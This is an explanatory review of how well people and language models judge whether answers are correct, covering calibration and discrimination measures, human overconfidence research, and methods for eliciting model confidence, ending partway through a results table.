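# How well people and language models judge whether an answer will be correct, and how prompts change the judgement

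## What counts as a good judgement of whether an answer is right

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student does both when she skips an exam question because she doubts she can solve it, or returns to an answer she was unsure of. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied monitoring by asking people a question, asking how sure they are of their answer, and comparing their confidence with whether the answer was right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes an early conclusion by the psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally went together but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy".

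The same method works on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every token that could come next. It can answer exam questions, and it can also reply when a user asks how sure it is. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, argue that people who take advice from models need this information to know when the advice is dependable.

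There are four cases: people judge their own answers, models judge their own answers, people predict which questions a model will get right, and models predict how a person or another model will do. Strictly, only judging one's own answers is metacognition; judging what someone else knows is closer to what psychologists call theory of mind. But every case produces a stated probability for each answer and a mark of right or wrong, so most of the measures below apply to all four.

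A prospective judgement ("would I get this right?") is made before answering and rests on the question and whatever the judge knows about the answerer. A retrospective judgement ("did I get this right?") is made afterwards, so it can also draw on the answer itself and on how the attempt went, such as whether a second candidate answer came to mind. Deciding whether to attempt a question or pass it to a colleague requires a prospective judgement, while deciding which finished answers to check requires a retrospective one. An experiment that compares a person who has seen the answer with a model that hasn't tells us little about how well either of them judges.

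Estimating how many of 100 questions one got right is a different task from judging each answer. If a person guesses 90 and scores 70, she may be reluctant to admit to a poor result, or she may be unable to tell her good answers from her bad ones. As Fleming and Lau point out, a single overall rating isn't enough to tell which. Even if she guesses 70 and scores 70, she may have no idea which 70 she got right. Most of the measures therefore need a confidence rating for each answer.

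### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

For each of $N$ answers, a judge states a confidence $f_i$ between 0 and 1 that answer $i$ is right. The outcome $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right, 80% are right. The crudest check compares the judge's average confidence with the overall percentage of answers that are right.

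$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Averages can hide a good deal, though. A judge who is far too sure on hard questions and far too cautious on easy ones may come out at zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation between groups by sorting the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_m$ in each:

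$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

An early version of expected calibration error (ECE), in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), used ten bins. ECE has since become the usual calibration measure in machine learning, partly because of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade before. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the number is an estimate from a finite sample. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that changing the number of bins can change the score even when the judgements stay the same, and that one wildly wrong prediction may barely move it.

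Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC}=P(f_{\text{right}}>f_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(f_{\text{right}}=f_{\text{wrong}})$$

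An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", which is a curve. Each point on the curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and moving the threshold along the scale traces the whole curve.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the extreme case of a judge who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The judge's discrimination is perfect because every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one, but the calibration is terrible because the answers given 99% are never right.

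Many older psychology studies of memory report the gamma correlation instead. Gamma uses the same right–wrong pairs. It is the number in the correct order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the sum of the two, leaving out ties. Fleming and Lau advise against it because, in simulations, gamma shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Two groups may therefore differ in gamma because one gives lower ratings overall, even if both are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

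The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2$$

A judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. The attraction of the Brier score is that it is proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Let the true probability of a right answer be $p$ and the stated probability $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

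$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not contain $q$, so the judge's choice of $q$ does not affect it. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference, then with $p=0.7$ the expected penalty is $0.7(1-q)+0.3q=0.7-0.4q$. This falls as $q$ rises, so the best policy is to claim 100%. People face similar incentives outside the laboratory, and Steyvers and Peters note that their apparent over- or underconfidence can be optimal given what they stand to gain or lose. ECE has a different weakness, which is that a judge who knows exactly which answers are right can still get a perfect score of zero by stating the overall success rate every time.

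Because the Brier score mixes two things, it helps to take it apart. Group the answers by the confidence stated, with $N_j$ answers at confidence $f_j$, of which a share $\bar c_j$ are right, and let $\bar c$ be the share right overall. Then, following a decomposition by the meteorologist Murphy that Fleming and Lau set out,

$$\text{Brier}=\bar c(1-\bar c)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(f_j-\bar c_j)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(\bar c_j-\bar c)^2$$

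The first term depends only on how many answers are right. The middle sum measures miscalibration and adds to the penalty. The last sum, resolution, measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels and reduces the penalty. A Brier score can therefore be decent despite bad calibration if resolution is high enough to make up for it. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that engineers already train models against a proper score, yet the models are often uncalibrated.

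### Two judges and one hundred questions

Suppose somebody answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Judge A gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. Judge B gives each right answer a 95% chance and each wrong answer an 85% chance.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.22 |

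Judge A is perfectly calibrated because all the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 70%. Judge B's 95% group is all right, a gap of 0.05, and its 85% group is all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, these gaps give an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. This assumes ten bins of equal width. With five, both groups fall into the same bin, the gaps partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.22. Judge B correctly orders all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, while Judge A ties on every pair.

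The Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for Judge A and 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.85² ≈ 0.22 for Judge B. Judge A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Judge B has as much resolution as the data allow, which lowers its score by 0.21, but its miscalibration raises the score by about 0.22.

Which judge is better depends on what the judgements are used for. For decisions about the whole batch, such as whether to accept work that must be at least 65% correct or how much to set aside for errors, Judge A gives the right number and Judge B is badly misleading. Judge A is useless for finding the errors, however. An editor with time to check 30 of the answers would find all 30 mistakes by starting with Judge B's lowest ratings, but only about nine with Judge A, because she would be picking at random. She would need to use Judge B's ranking rather than the numbers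 themselves, because accepting every answer rated above 80% would mean accepting every mistake.

Anyone with a set of marked answers can correct Judge B's estimates by reading "95%" as 100% and "85%" as 0%, which reduces the Brier score on these questions to zero. This doesn't work for Judge A, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number. The correction assumes that Judge B's two numbers will separate right answers from wrong ones in the next batch of questions as they did in the marked one.

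### Why discrimination depends on skill at the task

AUROC tends to rise when the answerer gets better at the task, even if the judging does not improve, which is a serious flaw when comparing people with models.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions from noisy evidence, shows why. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. Each sentence gives the answerer some evidence, which the theory treats as a single number. Written sentences tend to produce higher numbers than spoken ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The answerer says "written" whenever the number exceeds a cutoff. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and two observable rates are enough to compute it:

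$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here the hit rate is the share of written sentences that the answerer calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that the answerer calls written. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the answerer does no better than guessing.

Suppose the answerer's confidence comes from the same evidence and rises as the number gets further from the cutoff. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) works out a case in which d′ is 2, the cutoff is midway between the peaks, and the answerer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the cutoff. The answerer then reports high confidence in 59% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones. The other rows here come from putting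 lower values of d′ into the paper's formulas, with the same rule for reporting confidence.

| d′ | Answers correct | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% |

The answerer uses all the available evidence in every row, but the gap between the last two columns still shrinks from 45 percentage points to zero. When d′ is 0, the right answers are lucky guesses, and the answerer can't tell by introspection which guesses were right.

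Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, turned this dependence into a measure. Their meta-d′, computed from the confidence ratings alone, is the d′ an ideal self-judge would have needed to produce those ratings. It has the same units as d′, so the ratio meta-d′/d′ (the M-ratio) expresses how much of the evidence behind the answers was also reflected in the confidence. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means a loss of 30%. In their experiment, a visual task with two options, people came close to the ideal, but the shortfall was statistically significant.

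A computer searches for the meta-d′ that makes the observed ratings most probable, while holding the answerer's lean towards one answer or the other fixed relative to d′. In their 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau tried this on ten million simulated trials. The simulated answerer had a d′ of 2, but the simulation added noise with a standard deviation of 1 between the answer and the confidence rating. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was a little over one half. They also describe two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their confidence ratings are equally useful to someone relying on them, but the more skilled observer is a much worse judge of their own answers, because their ratings leave half of the available information unused.

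The correction changes rankings in practice. Servajean and Servajean gave three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) three two-choice tasks on sentences, with at least 10,000 trials for each pairing of model and task and confidence rated from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, while AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model labelling sentences as positive or negative in tone had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral's model telling speech from writing. So when a study reports a higher AUROC for a model than for a less accurate person, the difference may come from the model's better answers rather than better judgement of them.

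The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero, because d′ is its denominator. It was designed for tasks with two possible answers. Researchers can apply it to open questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but the assumption of two equally wide bell curves may then fail. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent evidence that the ratio is not fully independent of skill or of a general tendency towards high confidence, though they still recommend it where it applies. It also rests on the assumption that the judge and the answerer use the same evidence. A teacher with the answer key, for example, can separate a pupil's right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, however little the pupil knows. Even in self-judgement the ratio can exceed 1, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, interpret as confidence that draws on information beyond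 what drove the answer. AUROC and the Brier score therefore remain the practical measures when one party judges another, and a fair comparison has two judges assess the same answers.

### How to obtain a language model's confidence

A person's confidence is whatever the person reports. With a language model there is a choice of methods, and it affects every measure above.

The most direct way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. The prompt requests a number or a phrase along with the answer, and the model writes "70%" or "I'm not sure". This is called verbalised confidence. The model generates it token by token like any other text, so the person asking needs no access to the model's internals.

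Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model computes while it writes. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, a single pass through the model gives a probability for each letter before the model writes one. If B has a probability of 0.62 and the model answers B, the token confidence is 0.62. Token confidence is harder to use on open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways ("Canberra", "It's Canberra") and the probability is spread across them. Any one wording can then have a low probability even when the total for that answer is high.

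A way round this is to turn the open question into a closed one. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of "yes" as the next token, usually as a share of the two possible replies:

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{P(\text{"yes"})}{P(\text{"yes"})+P(\text{"no"})}$$

Steyvers and Peters class this as an implicit method, even though it involves a question about correctness, because the model never states its confidence and the researcher infers it from the probabilities.

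The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Repeated runs can differ because language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia 20 times and answers "Canberra" 14 times, its confidence in "Canberra" is 0.7. The count measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that answers "Sydney" all 20 times gets a confidence of 1 for a wrong answer. The confidence also depends on the temperature, because a lower setting makes the answers agree more without adding to the model's knowledge.

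These numbers can differ for the same answer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that stated numbers and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. In the studies that Steyvers and Peters review, confidence from token probabilities tends to track the accuracy of individual answers more closely than verbalised confidence does. Verbalised confidence and repeated sampling need only the text that a model returns, whereas the other two methods need its token probabilities, which a company may not disclose. Token confidence in an answer and agreement among samples exist only once the model has begun to answer, so a prospective judgement has to come from asking the model about its future attempt, either as a stated number or as the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether it will get the question right.

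## How well people judge their own answers and other people's

People who can't recall a name are often sure that they would recognise it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested this feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. Participants first tried to answer questions from memory. When they failed, they said whether they would recognise the answer, and then they took a multiple-choice test. They predicted fairly well which of the missing answers they would recognise. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that the feeling also predicts how well people relearn the answers they missed.

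People can judge whether they know an answer even when they can't produce it. Koriat (1995) argues that they have no direct knowledge of what they know, but infer it from whatever comes to mind, such as a first letter or a related fact. The inference is usually right because these fragments usually are. He rejects the trace-access view, in which a monitor detects whether the answer is stored in memory, even when the person can't retrieve it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives a more general framework, in which remembering happens at one level and judgements about it rest on a simplified model of that level, which can be wrong. Koriat (1997) sorts the cues people use to predict their own recall into those that come from the material, from the conditions of study, and from the experience of remembering, such as how quickly an answer appears.

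The two explanations make different predictions about misleading questions. Koriat (1995) classified general-knowledge questions by how readily they bring any answer to mind and how often that answer is right. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that brought more answers to mind, whether or not people went on to recognise the right one. The feeling predicted recognition when the answers that came to mind were mostly right, but was unrelated or negatively related to it when they were mostly wrong. Koriat concluded that people have "no privileged access to the contents of their memory" beyond what they can retrieve.

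*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives an example of a deceptive question, which asks whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Ireland comes to mind first because of its cooking and its famine, but neither has anything to do with where the plant came from. A person who wrongly answers "Ireland" may feel as sure as one who knows the answer.

The speed at which an answer comes to mind can mislead people even when the answer is right. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) asked people easy trivia questions and had them predict whether they would later recall each answer without seeing the question again. People expected to remember the answers that had come fastest, but they remembered the slow ones better. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) found that people also feel more strongly that they know an answer when the question is familiar, and that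 the amount of information that comes to mind affects this feeling mostly when the question is already familiar.

People who rely on cues may still know more about their own answers than an observer does, because only they can tell what came to mind and how long it took.

### Overconfidence and the hard–easy effect

In the standard experiment on retrospective confidence, people choose between two answers and then say how likely it is that they chose correctly, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical results. Answers given 70% confidence are right about 60% of the time, and answers given 90% are right about 75% of the time. When people say they are certain, they are wrong about one time in five, and they have been willing to bet money on those answers.

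How much people misjudge their own accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?*, asked people whether drawings were by Asian or European children, a nearly impossible task. People got 53% right, about what guessing would give, but their average confidence was 68%. Overconfidence shrank as the questions got easier and turned into underconfidence above roughly 75% to 80% correct, a pattern called the hard–easy effect.

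Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three meanings of "overconfidence": overestimating one's own score, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. They measured all three in 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, the students gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The ranking error in the last column is the lead a student believed she had over the other person, minus her real lead.

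| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. Both errors reversed on easy quizzes. Moore and Healy suggest that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so they rely partly on their earlier expectations.

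People can misjudge their scores and how they compare with others without being vain or falsely modest, because their information is imperfect. Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 on a quiz, but it is hard and everyone scores 1. She has only a rough sense of how badly she did, so she gives that impression a weight of 0.8 and her earlier expectation a weight of 0.2. Her estimate of her own score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. She knows less about how another student did, so she weights the two equally and guesses 3. She has overestimated her own score by 0.8 and wrongly believes she is 1.2 points behind. If everyone scores 9 instead, the same weights give 8.2 for herself and 7 for the other student, so she underestimates her own score and wrongly believes she is ahead.

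Students showed the third kind of overconfidence at every level of difficulty, whether they were predicting their own scores or other people's. Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which each student gave about 90% probability, and the actual score fell inside it only 73% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest before the quiz, when the ranges contained the actual score 55% of the time, compared with 86% just after the students had taken it.

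### How much of the hard–easy effect is noise

Many psychologists took the hard–easy effect as evidence of a bias in how people think. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error in the judgements could produce similar patterns without any bias.

Suppose someone has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 hard questions correctly, and a 90% chance for each of 100 easy ones. She can accurately sense which questions are hard and which are easy, but her reports of confidence are noisy, and one time in five she says 90% for a hard question or 60% for an easy one.

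| | Says 60% | Says 90% | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard questions | 80 | 20 | 66% | 60% |
| 100 easy questions | 20 | 80 | 84% | 90% |

She seems overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, although her average confidence over all 200 questions exactly matches her accuracy, 75%. The errors can't cancel within either group, because a rating error can only raise her confidence on a hard question and lower it on an easy one. If we group the same answers by her rating instead, 84 of the 100 she rated at 90% are right (72 easy and 12 hard), so her high ratings look too high. Of those she rated at 60%, 66% are right, so her low ratings look too low.

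Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identify two further problems. On a confidence scale that starts at 50%, someone who gets half the questions right can't be scored as underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't be scored as overconfident. Also, a person who gets a few extra questions wrong by chance looks both less able and more overconfident.

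Some researchers also suspect that part of people's overconfidence on quizzes comes from how the questions are chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so they include too many questions where a sensible guess is wrong. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of ordinary quiz questions with 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the ordinary sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 percentage points on the ordinary sets and 1 on the random ones. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the difference. Among sets with about 65% correct answers, overconfidence was 10 points for the ordinary questions and 5 for the random ones.

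In the researchers' own laboratory data, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck, it fell by 2 points for the same rise, and the margin of error included zero.

Harvey (1997) replies that people who call overconfidence an artefact of noise are using the word for something different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. This is partly right, but noise is a fault too. Anyone who relies on the imaginary person above will find that the answers she rates at 90% are right 84% of the time, whatever the cause. The cause matters for the remedy, because averaging several of her ratings for the same question would reduce noise but not bias. The excessive certainty that Moore and Healy found is harder to attribute to noise than the hard–easy effect is, because it appeared on easy quizzes too.

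### Do the least skilled know it least?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who do badly also have trouble recognizing it, because the skills needed to get an answer right are often the same skills needed to see that it is wrong. In their first study, 65 Cornell University students rated jokes, and Kruger and Dunning compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, or better than 12% of the others, but placed themselves at the 58th. Three more studies of Cornell students found similar results when students estimated how their test scores ranked.

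| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

People at the bottom are bound to overestimate their rank somewhat on average, because people know their rank only roughly and so their estimates vary less than their actual ranks do. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* points out that the analysis also uses the test score twice, once to sort people into quarters and again to calculate their error. A student who scores low because of a bad day can therefore both drop into the bottom quarter and look overconfident.

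Kruger and Dunning knew about this objection, which statisticians call regression to the mean. They answered that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at the top and the bottom, whereas the errors at the bottom were much larger. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, replied that most people also think they are better than average, and that the two effects together are enough. Suppose every student, good or bad, follows the same rule:

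$$\text{estimated percentile}=65+0.2\times(\text{actual percentile}-50)$$

The bottom quarter averages 12.5 but estimates 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter averages 87.5 but estimates 72.5, which is 15 points too low. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found, even though the rule makes everyone equally poor at judging where they stand. With 50 in place of 65, the errors would be 30 points in each direction, so the asymmetry comes from people's belief that they are better than average. When Krueger and Mueller repeated the research, they found no sign that differences in metacognitive skill explained the errors.

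The best opposing evidence is a training experiment in Kruger and Dunning's fourth study. In each problem, students saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and had to say which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The answer is A and 4. Choosing 7 is a tempting mistake, because that card can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5.

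Half the students then had a short lesson in this kind of logic, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson lowered their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0 and correctly marked 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong. Those without the lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3 and marked only 3.5 correctly.

Regression can't explain why a lesson changed the students' view of a test they had already taken. The experiment shows that people can't detect a mistake when they don't know the rule it breaks, and that they can once they learn the rule. But that doesn't make the original graph good evidence, because the experiment doesn't show how much of the 40 or 50 points in the table comes from this effect. Low scorers would also discriminate poorly for the reason signal detection theory gives, whatever their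 metacognitive skill.

Asking for percentiles also makes the effect look bigger, because people need to know how others did to estimate them. In the logic study, the bottom quarter overestimated their percentile by 50 points but their score by only 4.6 questions out of 20 (14.2 estimated, 9.6 actual). An article on Social Science Space reports that when researchers asked students to estimate their own scores, nearly 80% of the unskilled students were fairly close and 3.9% guessed well below their real score. Low scorers tend to overestimate how well they did, but most have some idea.

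### What practice and feedback change

Weather forecasters are an exception to the usual overconfidence. When Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the evidence in 1976, they found forecasters quite well calibrated and almost everyone else poorly calibrated. Forecasters had spent years attaching probabilities to their predictions every day, and they soon found out whether they were right. The reviewers suggested that this experience might explain the forecasters' skill, but there was little research at the time on whether training could give other people the same skill.

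In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether training improves calibration. Participants went through 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. In *Categorical Confidence* (1983), Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspect that the few methods that work do so by hinting at the desired response, without giving people a better sense of how much they know. That would explain why participants improved so quickly, since a person can learn to say "75%" instead of "90%" in one session.

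Steyvers and Peters report that in recent research, training mostly improves calibration, with no evidence that it improves discrimination. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* found a similar pattern for expertise in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than non-experts, but their confidence was little better at separating more accurate answers from less accurate ones, and they were at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong.

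Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. Moore and Healy's students saw their real scores after each of the 18 quizzes but were no better at estimating them by the end. Easy and hard quizzes came in random order, so always guessing lower would have helped on some and hurt on others.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved people's calibration without feedback by having them write down a reason why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Writing down a reason in its favour did not help. The researchers took this as a sign that people normally look for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen.

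Forecasting tournaments are a harder test of judgement because nobody can look up the answer. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Forecasters who were trained in probabilistic reasoning, worked in a team or revised their forecasts often tended to be more accurate. But people who share information and follow the news also learn more about the events, so better forecasts don't necessarily mean that the forecasters became better at judging how much they knew.

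### Judging what other people know

When people guess whether someone else knows an answer, they usually start from whether they know it themselves. Nickerson (1999) reviewed the evidence in *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know* and concluded that this generally works well, because most people share a great deal of knowledge, but that people often do it uncritically and overestimate what others know. Economists and psychologists call this error the curse of knowledge.

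In Moore and Healy's quizzes, students guessing another participant's score guessed about 0.3 points higher for each extra point they scored themselves, even after allowing for how difficult the quiz was for everyone. This is reasonable for a student who doesn't know how hard others found the quiz, because her own result is the best clue she has. But she can't tell how much of that result reflects the quiz's difficulty and how much reflects her own knowledge of a subject such as geography. Students also had a weaker sense of how far off they might be when judging someone else's score. The correlation between the width of the range a student gave and the size of her error was 0.54 for her own score and only 0.23 for the other person's.

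The top quarter of students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study underestimated their rank because they assumed that others had found the test equally easy. They put themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th, although they estimated their own scores almost exactly (16.9 questions out of 20, against an actual 16.4). After marking five other students' papers some weeks later, they raised their estimate of their own rank. Students from the bottom quarter marked the same kind of papers and did not lower theirs. They also marked less accurately. The correlation between their marks and the real scores averaged 0.37, against 0.66 for the top quarter.

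*Predicting Others' Memory Performance* (Tullis and Fraundorf, 2017) extends the study of cues from judging one's own memory to judging other people's. A judge can draw on the material itself, such as whether a word is common, and on their own experience of learning it. That experience is useful when the judge meets the question in much the same state as the other person. A teacher who tries an exam question before looking at the answer finds out where it is confusing, and pupils may well be confused in the same place. If she reads the answer first, the question will seem easy to her for a reason that doesn't apply to them. People who know how things turned out generally overestimate how much they knew beforehand and how much others knew. Experience also misleads when only the judge has had it, such as having read about the topic that morning.

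People often have to judge how much someone knows only from what that person says. In *How Experts and Novices Judge Other People's Knowledgeability From Language Use*, Bower and colleagues (2024) asked one group of people to answer questions on topics such as basketball and to describe pictures related to them. A second group read descriptions by two people and decided which of them knew more. When they read a single description from each, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers who knew little about the topic gave credit for specific statements whether they were true or false, while knowledgeable readers judged people less knowledgeable for specific statements that were false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites the study in warning that non-experts may miss a language model's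 mistakes.

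## Three views of what a model's confidence reflects

When a language model gives an answer 80% confidence, the number may reflect what that model knows, a general sense of how hard such questions are, or how it was prompted. Liu and colleagues found that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models, and that studies reach opposite conclusions about whether models have it.

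Much of the disagreement is among three views. The self-knowledge view is that a model carries a usable signal of which questions it can answer correctly, and that the right method can extract it. The shared-difficulty view is that a model's confidence tracks which questions are hard for language models in general, but carries little information about that model's particular strengths. The measurement view is that much of the confidence researchers report comes from how they ask for it and score it.

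### The self-knowledge view

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argued that language models have self-knowledge. Later work has built on their argument or disputed it.

1. A language model's token probabilities are well calibrated on text like its training data. They are also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, if the prompt shows the options with letters.
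2. Asking whether a proposed answer is true turns any open question into a choice between two options, so a model can apply the same ability to its own answers.
3. Different models can answer different questions, so a model that learns to predict its own successes learns something about itself.
4. Both kinds of judgement improve with larger models and more suitable prompts. A poor result in one format may therefore be the fault of the format.

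The experiments are now dated. The largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chatbots.

The researchers had models answer trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and Lambada, a test of filling in a passage's missing word. They then showed each model one of its answers and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Without examples from the same task in the prompt, the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples mostly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped it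 judge any one of them, though less so for maths and code.

This method tests a model's knowledge of the world more than its knowledge of itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. A smaller model's answers were also easier for models of every size to judge than a larger model's.

To test self-knowledge more directly, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question, a model made 30 attempts. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training penalty for a prediction $p$ was then

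$$-20\ln p-10\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=2/3$, the share of attempts that succeeded.

One version of the 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia. Another trained on every task in the table except the maths problems.

| Test | AUROC: trivia training | AUROC: four-task training | Brier: trivia training | Brier: four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
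| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
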